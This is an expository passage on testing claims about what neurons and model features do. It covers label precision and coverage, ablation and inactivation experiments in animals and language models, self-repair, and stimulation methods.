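Oikarinen and colleagues swap the terms "precision" and "recall" because they ask how well the label predicts the unit's activity, rather than how well the unit detects the concept, but their argument is the same. A common way to check a label is to show people the inputs that activate the unit most strongly and ask whether the label fits them. This measures only precision in this report's sense, so the label "animal" would score as well as "pet". *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) also criticizes this check because it misses the unit's weaker activations and any inputs that fit the label but don't activate the unit.

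To find better scores, Oikarinen and colleagues took units with known concepts and corrupted the correct labels in two ways. In one test they removed the label from a random half of the inputs that had it, and in the other they added it to as many inputs without the concept as there were with it. A reliable score should fall in both tests. Only 5 of the 18 scores they examined passed, among them overlap and the ordinary correlation between label and activity. The difference in mean response failed. So did the ROC area, calculated in either direction, when the concept was rare. The base rate is again the reason. If pets are rare in a large collection, a pet unit has an ROC area close to 1 for "dog", because it fires on every dog and the cats it also fires on are a tiny share of the non-dogs.

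A narrow set of inputs can make a wrong label look right even to a careful reader. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known example. It examined the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. In a collection of questions from Quora, these were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they were about historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they were about characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each collection alone would have supported a different label with confidence.

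Bolukbasi and colleagues then examined the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of 25 randomly chosen neurons. Two annotators agreed on a pattern in 80 per cent of these sets, but in only 14 per cent of sets of ten random sentences. The patterns were therefore real, but they changed with the text collection, and each neuron averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections. Random directions in the model's activity, which nobody would expect to represent anything, produced patterns just as often as neurons did.

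Bolukbasi and colleagues give a geometrical explanation. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest in any direction are therefore likely to be close together and similar, so the pattern may reflect the dataset more than the neuron. The researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets, so the final check in the procedure should include inputs of a quite different kind.

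Neuron 221 also illustrates the problem of correlated properties. The Quora questions shared both a subject, songs, and the wording "What is the meaning of...", so it is impossible to tell from those sentences alone which property the neuron responded to. Testing it on differently worded questions about songs, and on questions with the same wording about other subjects, would separate the two.

Some units have more than one meaning. If a unit fires on both rivers and bank loans, a label that mentions only rivers is too narrow, and someone who looks only at the strongest activations may never see the loans. Other units fit no label. *DECODE* (2026), a study of failures in automatic labelling, includes a category for features that fire on a mixture of inputs with no coherent pattern. It also notes that different scores for the same label can conflict, and that there is no independent correct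 answer to check them against.

### Recent tests of automatic labels

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a procedure that avoids several of these mistakes. One language model writes a label from examples that include weak activations as well as the strongest. A second model is given the label and excerpts from articles the first never saw, and predicts which excerpts fire the feature. To make the test harder, some of the negative examples are excerpts that fire a similar feature. The two models also swap roles. The standard test uses up to 50 excerpts that fire the feature and 50 that do not. This balance is reasonable for comparing labels, but far less than half of real text fires the feature, so the score is a poor guide to a label's precision in use.

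*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports the most favourable recent result, for features from a system that searches medical texts. Five medical experts read a feature's label and a passage and rated how likely the feature was to fire. Their averaged ratings were right for 27 of 30 passages, with an ROC area of 0.92. In all three errors, the feature fired when the experts expected it not to. The study sampled from the 60 features with the best interpretability scores, so the result shows how well good labels work rather than typical ones. The experts made no errors on the 15 passages where the feature didn't fire, but with so few passages, the true error rate on such passages could still be as high as about 18 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

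Coverage has received less attention than precision. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured it without using labels. They collected 15 passages that fired a feature, asked a language model to write ten new passages of the same kind, and counted how many of the new ones fired it. Most features did well, but of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new passages were poor imitations, they asked people to compare passages that had failed to fire a feature with ones that had fired it, without saying which were which. The judges rated 79 per cent of the failures indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, against 83 per cent for genuine examples.

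About 6 per cent of well-labelled features therefore have poor coverage. The share across all features is probably higher, because Tian and colleagues had to leave out rare features and those that stopped firing on shortened passages. Average coverage also fell as autoencoders grew larger. One known cause of low coverage is that training rewards an autoencoder for using few features at once, so a mathematics feature may not fire on a passage about algebra because a more specific algebra feature is already active.

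Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested whether a feature's label still holds when the same content appears in a different form. Serbian suits this test because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert one to the other letter by letter without changing a word. Karne took features of Google's Gemma 3 model that fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose labels in a public directory described subject matter. Such features should also fire on the same sentence in Serbian. At the deepest layer tested, they did not fire on 7 per cent of reworded English sentences, 26 per cent of Serbian sentences in Latin script and 35 per cent in Cyrillic.

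Karne selected features that fired on English and Russian, without requiring them to fire on Serbian, which explains part of the gap between English and Serbian. It cannot explain the difference between the two Serbian alphabets, because the selection treated them equally. Karne suggests that the features are least reliable on the forms of text that are rarest in the training data. The labels did not indicate this, so an auditor who relied on a feature labelled "violent content" would not know that it might miss the same content in another script. Karne adds that a more general feature may fire instead, so a miss by one feature does not show that the model failed to register the content.

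Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, labels for the autoencoders' features scored about as well as those for trained models. A random network still turns different words into different patterns of activity, so a feature can reliably pick out a word even if the network makes no use of it. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from a randomised model. A high label score is evidence about which inputs activate a feature, but it is weak evidence that the model learned the concept.

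### From activity to function

Most people who measure selectivity hope to learn what a unit does. Bernard (2020), in *On Fallacies in Neuroscience*, describes a familiar pattern of reasoning from brain imaging, in which researchers see that a region Z becomes active when people feel fear. They conclude that someone whose region Z is active must be afraid, and that region Z processes fear.

Inferring fear from activity in Z is called reverse inference. It takes "if people are afraid, Z is active" to mean "if Z is active, people are afraid", an error that logicians call affirming the consequent. In Bernard's example, if Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, he was a great writer, and he was a great writer, but it doesn't follow that he wrote *Hamlet*. If Z also becomes active when people hear a child laugh, its activity doesn't show that they are afraid.

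The experiment measured coverage, the share of fearful moments on which Z is active, but the conclusion is about precision, the share of Z's activity that occurs during fear. A researcher could fix this part of the problem by measuring how often Z is active in other states and how common fear is, then putting those numbers into the precision formula to get a probability.

The conclusion that Z processes fear can't be repaired this way, because a region could have perfect precision and coverage and still contribute nothing, like unit C in the five-unit circuit. Bernard would accept that Z may be involved in fear, as a hypothesis for further experiments. Experiments are also needed to test whether removing highly selective units tends to have a larger effect than removing less selective ones.

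The gap is just as wide in artificial networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of research on model internals, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that work between about 2016 and 2019 produced a rich catalogue of information present in models' activity, and that researchers still need to consider carefully what they can conclude from such findings. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treat each label for a neuron as two claims. The first is that the neuron fires on all text that refers to the concept and on no other text, and the second is that the concept affects what the model does through that neuron. They tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. Even GPT-4's most confident labels had high error rates on the first claim and little or no support for the second.

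In animals, the experimenter can also be wrong about the behaviour that accompanies the activity. *Toward Standardized Guidelines for Investigating Neural Circuit Control of Behavior* (Lewis, Calipari and Siciliano, 2021) describes an experiment in which a sound warned animals of an electric shock from the floor. Researchers usually assume that an animal that stays still after such a sound is freezing in fear. But some of these animals had learned to cling to the wall of the chamber, where they stayed still, out of reach of the shock. An automatic analysis would have scored them as afraid, and researchers could have reported any neuron that responded to the sound as a fear neuron, when its activity may have been related to escape or climbing.

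## Removing a unit to test whether it is needed

An experimenter who removes a unit and measures the loss of behaviour can misjudge the unit's role in two ways. The behaviour may survive even though the unit normally helps produce it, or it may fail even though the unit only keeps some other part running.

### Removing part of a brain

Slonina, Poole and Bizley compare the available methods in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (2022), a review of hearing research. The methods differ mainly in how quickly they act, how long their effects last, and what else they disturb.

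| Method | How it works | Time course | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | Destroys the tissue | Permanent | Damages nerve fibres passing through and the blood supply; connected areas may degenerate |
| Drug | Makes cells stop firing, often by activating their inhibitory receptors | Starts within minutes, can last days | The drug spreads into neighbouring areas |
| Cooling | Lowers the temperature until firing drops | Starts within minutes; firing can take an hour to recover | Cooled blood vessels carry the cold elsewhere; deep layers may keep firing |
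| Chemogenetics | A drug acts on receptors that researchers have added to chosen cells | Minutes to hours | Cells that did not take up the receptor keep firing |
| Optogenetics | Light acts on proteins that researchers have added to chosen cells | Milliseconds upwards | Light reaches only part of the area; activity may fall without stopping |

With every method, silencing the whole target risks silencing its neighbours too, which exaggerates the target's importance. Sparing the neighbours risks leaving part of the target active, which can hide its importance because the remaining part may be enough for some of the behaviour.

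Removing a unit can also affect the circuit in ways the experimenter did not intend. Experimenters often silence cortex indirectly, by using light to excite the cells that inhibit its main neurons. In one experiment that Slonina and colleagues describe, researchers instead suppressed inhibitory cells in one layer. This could have increased excitation in the layers that follow, but inhibitory cells there became more active, and the network corrected the imbalance within milliseconds. Experimenters therefore have to record from the tissue during the removal to know what it did.

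### Removing part of a model

For models, Barez and colleagues list zero, the unit's average, and its value on another input as the usual replacement values. Each gives a different meaning to "without the unit". The unit may never be zero in normal use, in which case later parts of the model receive inputs that did not occur in training. The average keeps the unit's typical contribution and removes only its variation, which is why mean ablation misses the always-on unit D in the five-unit circuit. Resampled ablation uses the unit's value on another input chosen at random, which is realistic but brings in whatever information that input contained.

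Researchers can also remove a direction from the model's activity without using an autoencoder. If a is the list of activity values at one point in the model and d is a direction of length 1, projecting out d means

a ← a − (a · d)d

where a · d measures how far a points along d. The result differs from setting a feature to zero whenever directions overlap. Suppose feature 1 has direction (1, 0) and activity 2, and feature 2 has direction (0.6, 0.8) and activity 5. Together they produce a = (2 + 3, 4) = (5, 4). Setting feature 1 to zero leaves (3, 4), which is feature 2 intact. Projecting out the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 4), which also deletes part of feature 2. Projection is thorough, and suits a researcher who wants to be sure that nothing remains along a direction. But a loss of behaviour afterwards may be due to other features that share the direction.

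### Scoring the loss

Barez and colleagues give formulas for how much a behaviour depends on a set of units S. Let M be a measure of performance, such as the margin by which the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one, averaged over many prompts. Their necessity score is

Necessity = 1 − (M with S ablated) / (M intact)

This score is the earlier necessity difference as a share of the original performance. If the margin is 4 in the intact model and 1 after the ablation, the score is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

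Specificity compares the effect on the target behaviour with the effect on a chosen list of other behaviours. If s(B) is the drop in M that the ablation causes for behaviour B, then

Specificity = |s(target)| / sum of |s(B)| over the target and the control behaviours

In the example, the target margin drops by 3. If the margins for two control behaviours drop by 0.5 each, specificity is 3 / (3 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.75.

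The necessity score treats M = 0 as no behaviour. In a test with two answers, a model that guesses is right half the time, so a fall in accuracy from 100 to 50 per cent means the ability is completely lost, but the score is only 0.5. Subtracting the chance rate from both accuracies first gives a score of 1. The score can exceed 1 if the ablated model is more likely to give the wrong answer than the right one.

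Specificity depends on which controls are measured. A set whose removal harms ten behaviours equally scores 0.1 if all ten are measured, and 0.5 if only the target and one other are. The score ignores the size of the effect, so an ablation that barely changes the target and leaves the controls alone scores a perfect 1. It also ignores direction, so it treats an ablation that improves the target the same as one that damages it. A reader needs the drop in each behaviour to interpret the ratio.

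An average of 0.5 could mean that every prompt lost half its margin, or that half the prompts lost all of it. Barez and colleagues propose separating these cases by also measuring the share of prompts on which the ablation shifts M by more than a preset threshold.

### Why a random set has to go too

Setting any fifteen features to zero disturbs a model. A drop in performance is evidence about the chosen features only if it is larger than the drop from removing similar ones, so Barez and colleagues recommend ablating random sets of the same size for comparison.

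Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, used this control when they looked for features that detect grammatical errors. They took pairs of sentences that differ in one word, one grammatical and one not, and picked the features that responded most to the ungrammatical sentence. If these features lower the probability the model assigns to ungrammatical sentences, ablating them should raise it. Hardy and Padó required the ablation to raise that probability more than ablating a random set did, to leave the probability of grammatical sentences almost unchanged, and to affect ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones.

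Candidate features usually passed the first of three tests and failed one of the others. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, ablating the candidates raised the log-probability of bad sentences by 0.26, while ablating random features lowered it by 0.02. The candidates therefore mattered, but not specifically for agreement, because ablating them also raised the log-probability of good sentences by 0.23. Across six models and thirteen kinds of grammatical rule, only one of the 78 combinations passed all three tests with statistical significance. Hardy and Padó conclude that the features mostly carry information about fluency in general.

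An ablation test needs control units that are active as well as equal in number to the units being tested. Nearly all of an autoencoder's features are at zero on any given input, so ablating a control set drawn from the whole list would do almost no damage, and ablating nearly any active set would do more. Hardy and Padó drew their controls from features with a non-zero score for the difference between good and bad sentences, which excludes features that never fire. A stricter control would also match how strongly the features fire, since that determines how much the ablation changes the model's activity.

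Drawing many random control sets also helps, because a single one doesn't show how much random sets vary. If removing the chosen set does more damage than removing each of 99 random sets, the probability of that happening by luck is 1 in 100.

### A region that tracks decisions and a removal that changes nothing

Experiments on animals use different controls for the same purpose, such as an injection of salt water or a test in a part of the visual field that the drug does not affect. Katz, Yates and colleagues used both in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (2016).

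The experimenters trained monkeys to watch a moving pattern for about a second, judge its overall direction, and report it by looking at one of two targets. They recorded from two areas of the cortex, the middle temporal area (MT), where neurons respond to visual motion, and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP). LIP neurons gradually increased or decreased their firing during the motion, and did so faster when the motion was stronger, as one would expect of cells that add up evidence until the animal decides.

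Katz and colleagues used choice probability to measure how closely each neuron followed the monkey's choices. Choice probability is the ROC area from the previous section, computed between trials with the same stimulus but different choices. It averaged 0.54 in MT, barely above chance, and 0.70 in LIP. On this evidence, LIP was a much better candidate than MT for the place where the decision happens.

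The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that silences cell bodies but not passing fibres, into one area or the other. In six sessions with MT silenced, the monkeys' sensitivity to motion fell by 68.5 per cent. Performance recovered when the researchers moved the pattern to a part of the visual field outside the silenced region, so drowsiness did not explain the loss. In 21 sessions with LIP silenced, sensitivity fell by 3.7 per cent, which was not distinguishable from no change, and the monkeys showed no new preference for either target.

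When silencing an area doesn't impair an animal's performance, the area may still normally contribute to the task. The drug may not have worked, or the measurement may have been too coarse to detect a loss. Another area may do the same job or have taken it over. The animal may also solve the task without using the silenced area. Slonina and colleagues describe animals trained to tell rising tones from falling ones. Removing auditory cortex severely impairs them if both tones cover the same range of frequencies. If the ranges overlap only in part, the loss is mild, because the animals can go by the first and last frequencies without judging the direction.

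Katz and colleagues ruled out several of these. Recordings a millimetre from the injection showed in every session that the neurons had gone quiet. In a separate task where the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets, silencing LIP reduced their choices of the target on the side opposite the injection by about 9 percentage points on average, so the injection did affect behaviour. They also placed both targets on the side that the silenced LIP serves, to limit help from the other hemisphere, and again saw no clear loss. Finally, they looked for a loss that faded during or between sessions and found none.

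They concluded that LIP's decision signals are not critical for the judgement and may reflect secondary processes. They allowed that LIP might still contribute, but that other areas do overlapping work that makes it unnecessary in this task. In terms of the five-unit circuit, LIP could be like C, which does nothing, or like A, which has a backup.

### The same region, silenced more widely

*Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues, 2022) later made the second possibility look more likely. The researchers first mapped the part of LIP where neurons stay active while a monkey plans an eye movement. They then silenced about one and a half times the volume that Katz and colleagues had, in one hemisphere of each of four monkeys. Two of the monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which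 of two flashes came first.

All four monkeys began to avoid the target on the side opposite the silenced hemisphere. In the sessions with a clear early bias, they chose correctly on about 60 per cent of trials when the correct target was on the avoided side, and on 80 to 100 per cent when it was on the other side. The bias had almost disappeared after 500 trials, and in the three monkeys that received muscimol it was also weaker in later sessions. The neurons stayed silent throughout, so the recovery came from other neurons. Averaging over whole sessions would have hidden most of the effect.

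Jeurissen and colleagues think Katz and colleagues silenced only a fraction of the relevant neurons, which would weaken the effect and speed up compensation. They add that the moving pattern in the earlier study was so conspicuous that the monkeys may have had little need to add up evidence over time. Either possibility would explain the earlier null result, but the two studies did not test them directly.

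The later result does not fully support the earlier view of LIP's role either. Silencing LIP in one hemisphere reliably biased the monkeys' choices towards one side, but its effect on their sensitivity varied from monkey to monkey. Jeurissen and colleagues argue that a bias is to be expected, because the LIP in the other hemisphere still represents the evidence for both answers. But a bias would also appear if LIP only helped the monkeys attend to one side of space, and they describe it as consistent with partial neglect of that side. The experiment therefore shows that intact monkeys use LIP to make these choices, but not what they use it for.

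The monkeys chose almost normally after several hundred trials with LIP silenced in one hemisphere. Concluding from this null result that LIP is not needed for the decision would be too broad, because the result does not show what LIP did before the injection.

### Fast silencing and lasting loss

If compensation takes time, a rapid, brief removal should sometimes reveal a loss that a slow one hides. In earlier studies, inhibiting the hippocampus long after animals learned to fear something had no apparent effect on the memory. Goshen and colleagues repeated the test in 2011, using light to inhibit the hippocampus, and contradicted the earlier results, as the review *Catching the engram* recounts. Anderson and Sternberg cite the experiment as a case where rapid silencing produced a deficit but lesions of the same structure did not.

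Experiments with slower methods are broadly consistent with this. In *Tracking the Time-Dependent Role of the Hippocampus in Memory Recall Using DREADDs* (2016), researchers silenced the mouse hippocampus with a chemogenetic method that takes effect over minutes. This blocked recall of a fear memory one or two days old but not of one seven weeks old. By contrast, *Role of the hippocampus in systems consolidation of remote fear memory* (2026) reports that light directed at one subregion, CA1, impaired memories more than six months old.

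The speed of silencing plausibly explains why these experiments gave different results, since a slow method gives the animal time to find another way to recall the memory. But the experiments also differ in how many cells they silenced. In the chemogenetic study, the effect on four-week-old memories became statistically significant only after the researchers excluded the two mice in which the added receptor was weakest. Incomplete silencing may therefore explain some of the failures attributed to slowness.

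In *Sensation Movement and Learning in the Absence of Barrel Cortex*, Hong, Lacefield and colleagues (2018) used the same task to compare brief and permanent removal of the barrel cortex, the area that receives signals from the whiskers. They trained mice to move their whiskers until they touched an object and then press a lever for water. Briefly silencing the area with light impaired both whisker movement and detection, and destroying it did the same at first. But the mice with lesions recovered quickly, and recovered sooner if they returned to the task early. Mice that lost the area before any training learned the task normally.

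The effect of briefly silencing the barrel cortex suggests that mice need it for the task, but the eventual recovery of the lesioned mice suggests that they don't. One explanation is that intact mice use the barrel cortex and other areas can learn to replace it. Hong and colleagues suggest instead that removing it temporarily disrupts other structures, which can do the task themselves once the disruption has passed. Normal learning without the barrel cortex shows that mice can manage without it, but not whether intact mice use it.

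### What a loss can hide

The possibility that Hong and colleagues raise applies to every positive result. If removing a region stops a behaviour, the region may have produced the behaviour, or its sudden silence may have stopped another region from producing it. Neurologists use the term diaschisis for a loss of function in an undamaged area connected to a damaged one. Anderson and Sternberg also cite a 2015 paper by Otchy and colleagues, *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, as a case where a fast, reversible manipulation caused a deficit and a lesion did not.

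Silencing a region can show that it is necessary for a behaviour even if the region carries no information about the stimulus that triggers the behaviour. Suppose a neuron Q drives the behaviour and fires when its total input reaches 4. The stimulus adds 2, and a region P supplies a constant 3 whether the stimulus is there or not. Q's input is 5 with the stimulus and 3 without it, so Q fires exactly when the stimulus appears. If the experimenter suddenly silences P, the inputs drop to 2 and 0, Q never fires, and the behaviour stops.

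Now suppose that Q gradually adapts to its weaker input and its threshold drops to 1. Q again fires with the stimulus and stays silent without it, and the behaviour returns although P is still gone. A test would correctly find P necessary on the day of the removal and unnecessary a month later.

Anderson and Sternberg use the conflict between fast and slow removal to warn against trusting a lesion that has no effect. The title of Otchy and colleagues' paper is a warning about fast removal. The conflict alone does not show which warning is right, because a loss would appear only with fast silencing if other areas had replaced P, but also if Q had merely adjusted. Slonina and colleagues discuss the proposal that recovery from a permanent lesion is a sign of a permissive role, like petrol in a car. They are cautious about it because other circuits might also take over from an area that originally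 directed the behaviour.

Better evidence would come from recording Q while P is silent. If Q's firing collapses for every stimulus, P was probably supplying background drive. If Q still receives normal input from elsewhere but the behaviour fails, P more likely contributed something specific. It also helps to know whether recovery needs practice. The mice with lesions recovered faster when they returned to the task early, which suggests that they relearned something rather than recovering with time alone.

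### Self-repair in language models

A language model's weights stay fixed while a researcher ablates part of it, so the model cannot relearn during the test. Even so, other parts often change their output and the behaviour partly survives, which researchers call self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) review the history of self-repair and propose a new explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*.

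Wang and colleagues described an early case of compensation in GPT-2 Small. The model can complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a coin to" with "Anna", the name that appears only once. Some attention heads, components that move information from one word's position to another, copy the right name into the answer. When Wang and colleagues ablated these heads, other heads that had seemed to do little began to supply the name, and heads that had pushed against it did so less. McGrath and colleagues saw compensation between whole layers of another model, Chinchilla 7B, and named it the Hydra effect. McDougall and colleagues found a head that suppresses whatever word the model is about to predict, so ablating the source of the prediction also removes what triggers the suppression.

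The most systematic study of self-repair, according to Ahmad and colleagues, is by Rushing and Nanda. They traced part of the effect to a step that rescales the model's activity to a standard size, so removing one contribution enlarges the others. They traced another part to a few neurons that counteract an earlier head, and do so less when that head is ablated. They judged self-repair noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

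Ahmad and colleagues point out that these researchers all deleted a component first and then looked for parts that responded. A deletion compares the model in only two states, so it cannot distinguish a part that switches on when the component fails from a part that always responds in proportion to the component's activity.

### Ablation as a dose

To separate these possibilities, one needs to remove the component by degrees. Ahmad and colleagues did this with pairs of prompts that ask whether a statement is true or false. The statements in a pair are identical except that one is true and the other is not. Let a(x) be a neuron's activity on one prompt and a(x′) its activity on the partner. Define the midpoint and the contrast:

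m = (a(x) + a(x′)) / 2

Δ = a(x′) − a(x)

Replacing the neuron's activity with any value v then amounts to a dose

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

At λ = 1, the neuron keeps its own activity. At λ = −1, it has the activity it would have on the partner prompt, which fully reverses its signal. At λ = 0, its activity is midway between the two, which favours neither answer.

If a neuron's activity is 6 on one prompt and 2 on its partner, the midpoint is 4 and the contrast on the first prompt is 2 − 6 = −4. Setting the neuron to zero there gives a dose of λ = 2(4 − 0) / (−4) = −2. This pushes the neuron twice as far from the midpoint as a full reversal does, in the same direction, although a researcher might describe it as removing the neuron's signal. On the partner prompt the contrast is +4, so setting the neuron to zero gives λ = +2, which doubles the neuron's original signal. The table gives the dose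 for several replacement values.

| Replacement value | Dose on the prompt with activity 6 | Dose on the prompt with activity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | +1 | −1 |
| 5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4, the midpoint | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | −2 | +2 |

Mean ablation gives a dose of zero only if the dataset average equals the midpoint of the pair. Suppose the average is 5. For the neuron above, the dose is +0.5, which leaves half of the signal in place. For another pair on which the same neuron has activities of 4.5 and 3.5, the midpoint is still 4 but the contrast is −1, so the dose is 2(4 − 5) / (−1) = +2. The same replacement value thus weakens the signal on one pair and strengthens it on another. In resampled ablation, the dose depends on the randomly chosen input. Averaging over many prompts therefore mixes different doses, none of which the researcher chose.

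Like patching, the scale cannot show that a unit is necessary if the unit has the same activity on both prompts, as unit D has with and without the stimulus. Δ is then zero and the dose is undefined, although removing the unit can still stop the behaviour.

### The linear law

Ahmad and colleagues studied four open language models of seven to nine billion parameters. In each model, they identified one or two neurons that they call the core. Replacing the core's activity with its value on the partner prompt removed between 53 and 57 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer.

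They then looked at units later in the model whose output favours or suppresses words such as "true", "false", "lie" and "wrong". They chose these from the model's weights before doing any ablation. For each unit r, they set the core to a dose, replaced r's activity with its value on the partner prompt under the matching dose, and measured how much of the preference for the right answer disappeared. This is r's contribution E, which is negative if r works against the right answer. They found that

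E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the core, and γ is a constant slope. If γ is positive, r passes on the core's signal, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a relay. If γ is negative, r opposes the signal, and they call it a counterweight.

Suppose own = −0.5 and γ = −1.5. In the intact model, λ = 1 and the contribution is −2, so the unit works against the right answer. With the core at its midpoint, the contribution is −0.5. With the core reversed, it is −0.5 + 1.5 = +1, so the unit supports the right answer. The unit's response to the core is the same in all three cases, but a researcher who compared only the intact and reversed models would see its contribution rise by 3 and might describe it as a backup that compensated for the reversal.

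Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and of these 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and tested them at ½ and −½, where the typical error was 9 per cent of a unit's range of response. They also found that the size of γ tends to be greater when the direction the core writes matches the direction the later unit reads. This match can be calculated from the weights without running the model, and it predicts how strongly two units interact but not whether one opposes the other.

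They conclude that compensation is a standing property of the model. The counterweights already oppose the core in the intact model, and ablating the core releases them. They apply the same idea to the name task in GPT-2 Small. Of the ten heads their intervention could reach, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

The data support the claim well for the units tested. The opposition is measurable before any ablation and shrinks steadily as the core's signal shrinks, so it does not look like an emergency response. The evidence is too narrow to support a general theory of self-repair, though. The main experiments cover one task and one position in the text. The ratio of counterweights to relays reflects how the researchers chose the units. The response flattens beyond full reversal, so the linear relationship does not hold at the doses that zero ablation often gives. The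 law also leaves out three heads in GPT-2 Small, which may respond differently.

They found that rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response they checked, but it could matter more in the deletions that Rushing and Nanda studied. Deleting a large component may shrink the model's total activity, whereas swapping a neuron's activity for its value on a partner prompt need not.

The law implies that testing necessity with a single ablation mixes up two questions. The first is how much of the behaviour disappears when the core is removed. The release of the counterweights belongs in that answer because it really happens. The second is how much the core contributes while the model runs normally, which the ablation underestimates. If the core adds 10 to the margin and ablating it also removes 3 of opposition, the margin drops by only 7.

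### Removing units together

Counterweights are not the only reason a behaviour can survive an ablation. Unit B in the five-unit circuit covers for A without changing at all when A goes. The remedy is to remove both. The interaction between them is

Necessity(A and B together) − Necessity(A) − Necessity(B)

For A and B, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, and a positive value indicates that each can compensate for the loss of the other. If the behaviour needed both, each would have a necessity of 1 alone and the interaction would be 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If their contributions were additive, the interaction would be 0.

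Slonina and colleagues report a case from auditory cortex, where researchers had attributed a severe loss of the ability to locate sounds to damage in the primary area. Experimenters reproduced a loss of that size only when they cooled the primary area and a neighbouring area, the dorsal zone, at the same time. Earlier experiments aimed at the primary area had probably silenced part of the dorsal zone too. In a simpler case, Flood and colleagues found that fruit flies lost the response to sugar only when both Fdg neurons were dead.

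Ahmad and colleagues saw something similar in the models with two core neurons. Changing both neurons affected the later units more than changing either alone, and at small doses the combined effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects. They attribute this excess to the signal that one neuron still carries when only the other is changed.

Testing every combination of units quickly becomes impractical. An autoencoder with 10,000 features has about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples, so the experimenter has to choose which sets to test. One approach, which Ahmad and colleagues attribute to Gong and colleagues, is to ablate the main units first and then look for others whose ablation now does more damage than before. In the five-unit circuit, removing A first would reveal B. Barez and colleagues consider such redundant routes a main reason strict necessity is hard to establish.

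Removing enough units from any system will stop it from working, so the random control sets must be as large as the set under test. For example, removing a pair of units suggests that the pair is needed only if it does more damage than removing random pairs.

### Reading the result

A result is easier to interpret when it comes with a range of plausible effect sizes. When Katz and colleagues silenced LIP, sensitivity fell by 3.7 per cent, but a reader also needs to know how large a loss the experiment could have missed. If a test could not detect a 30 per cent loss, a null result is little evidence against a unit contributing 20 per cent. The table lists what each outcome may mean and what to do next.

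| Outcome of the removal | What it may mean | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour stays the same | The system does not need the unit in these conditions, or the removal was incomplete, or something else covers for it | Record during the removal; find a behaviour that it does change; look at the earliest trials; remove likely backups as well |
| The behaviour gets worse, but no more than with random sets | General damage | Match the random sets for activity as well as number |
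| The target and the control behaviours all get worse | The unit supports something they share, such as alertness in an animal or fluency in a model | Test that shared ability directly |
| Only the target behaviour gets worse | The system needs the unit in these conditions, either for its signal or to keep another part running | Record from the parts that receive its output; try other replacement values; activate the unit |
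| The behaviour gets worse and then recovers | Another part has taken over, or a part that lost its usual input has adjusted | Compare recovery with and without practice |
| The behaviour gets worse only when a second unit goes too | Either unit can cover for the other | Compare with random pairs; remove each again on its own |
| The behaviour improves | The unit was working against it, as a counterweight does | Vary the dose and see whether the effect changes in proportion |

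## Activating a unit to test whether it can produce the behaviour

Activation can identify units that can produce a behaviour but aren't necessary for it. A removal test would miss unit A in the five-unit circuit, for example, because B compensates for its loss. But activation may put the system into a state that never arises on its own.

### Current and light

The oldest method is electrical microstimulation, in which a fine electrode passes a small current into the tissue around its tip. When researchers stimulated a cluster of neurons in area MT that respond most strongly to one direction of motion, monkeys judging moving patterns reported that direction more often. The patterns were the same with and without the current, so the current must have changed the judgement.

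Microstimulation excites whatever lies near the electrode tip, including nerve fibres passing through to other areas, and the experimenter can only estimate how many cells respond. Butovas and Schwarz (2022), in *Local Neuronal Responses to Intracortical Microstimulation in Rats' Barrel Cortex*, found that a single pulse caused a brief volley of firing and then about 100 milliseconds of suppression. The volley was stable, but the response as a whole depended on whether the rat was moving its whiskers. A change in behaviour could therefore come from either the firing or the suppression.

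Light gives finer control, because only cells with an added light-sensitive protein respond to it. If the light floods the tissue, the number of active cells depends on how far it spreads and how many cells carry the protein. Two-photon stimulation, a newer method, focuses the light tightly enough to target individual cells. Light also heats tissue, and Slonina and colleagues point out that an animal may see the laser. Animals without the protein are a useful control for both problems, since the same light should not affect their behaviour.

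Even a well-aimed stimulus spreads through the connections between cells. *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* (Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues, 2020) cites work in which strongly stimulating one excitatory cell recruited about 2 per cent of nearby excitatory cells and about 30 per cent of nearby inhibitory ones. Most of this work used anaesthetised animals, so the figures may differ in awake ones.

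### Reading the effect from behaviour

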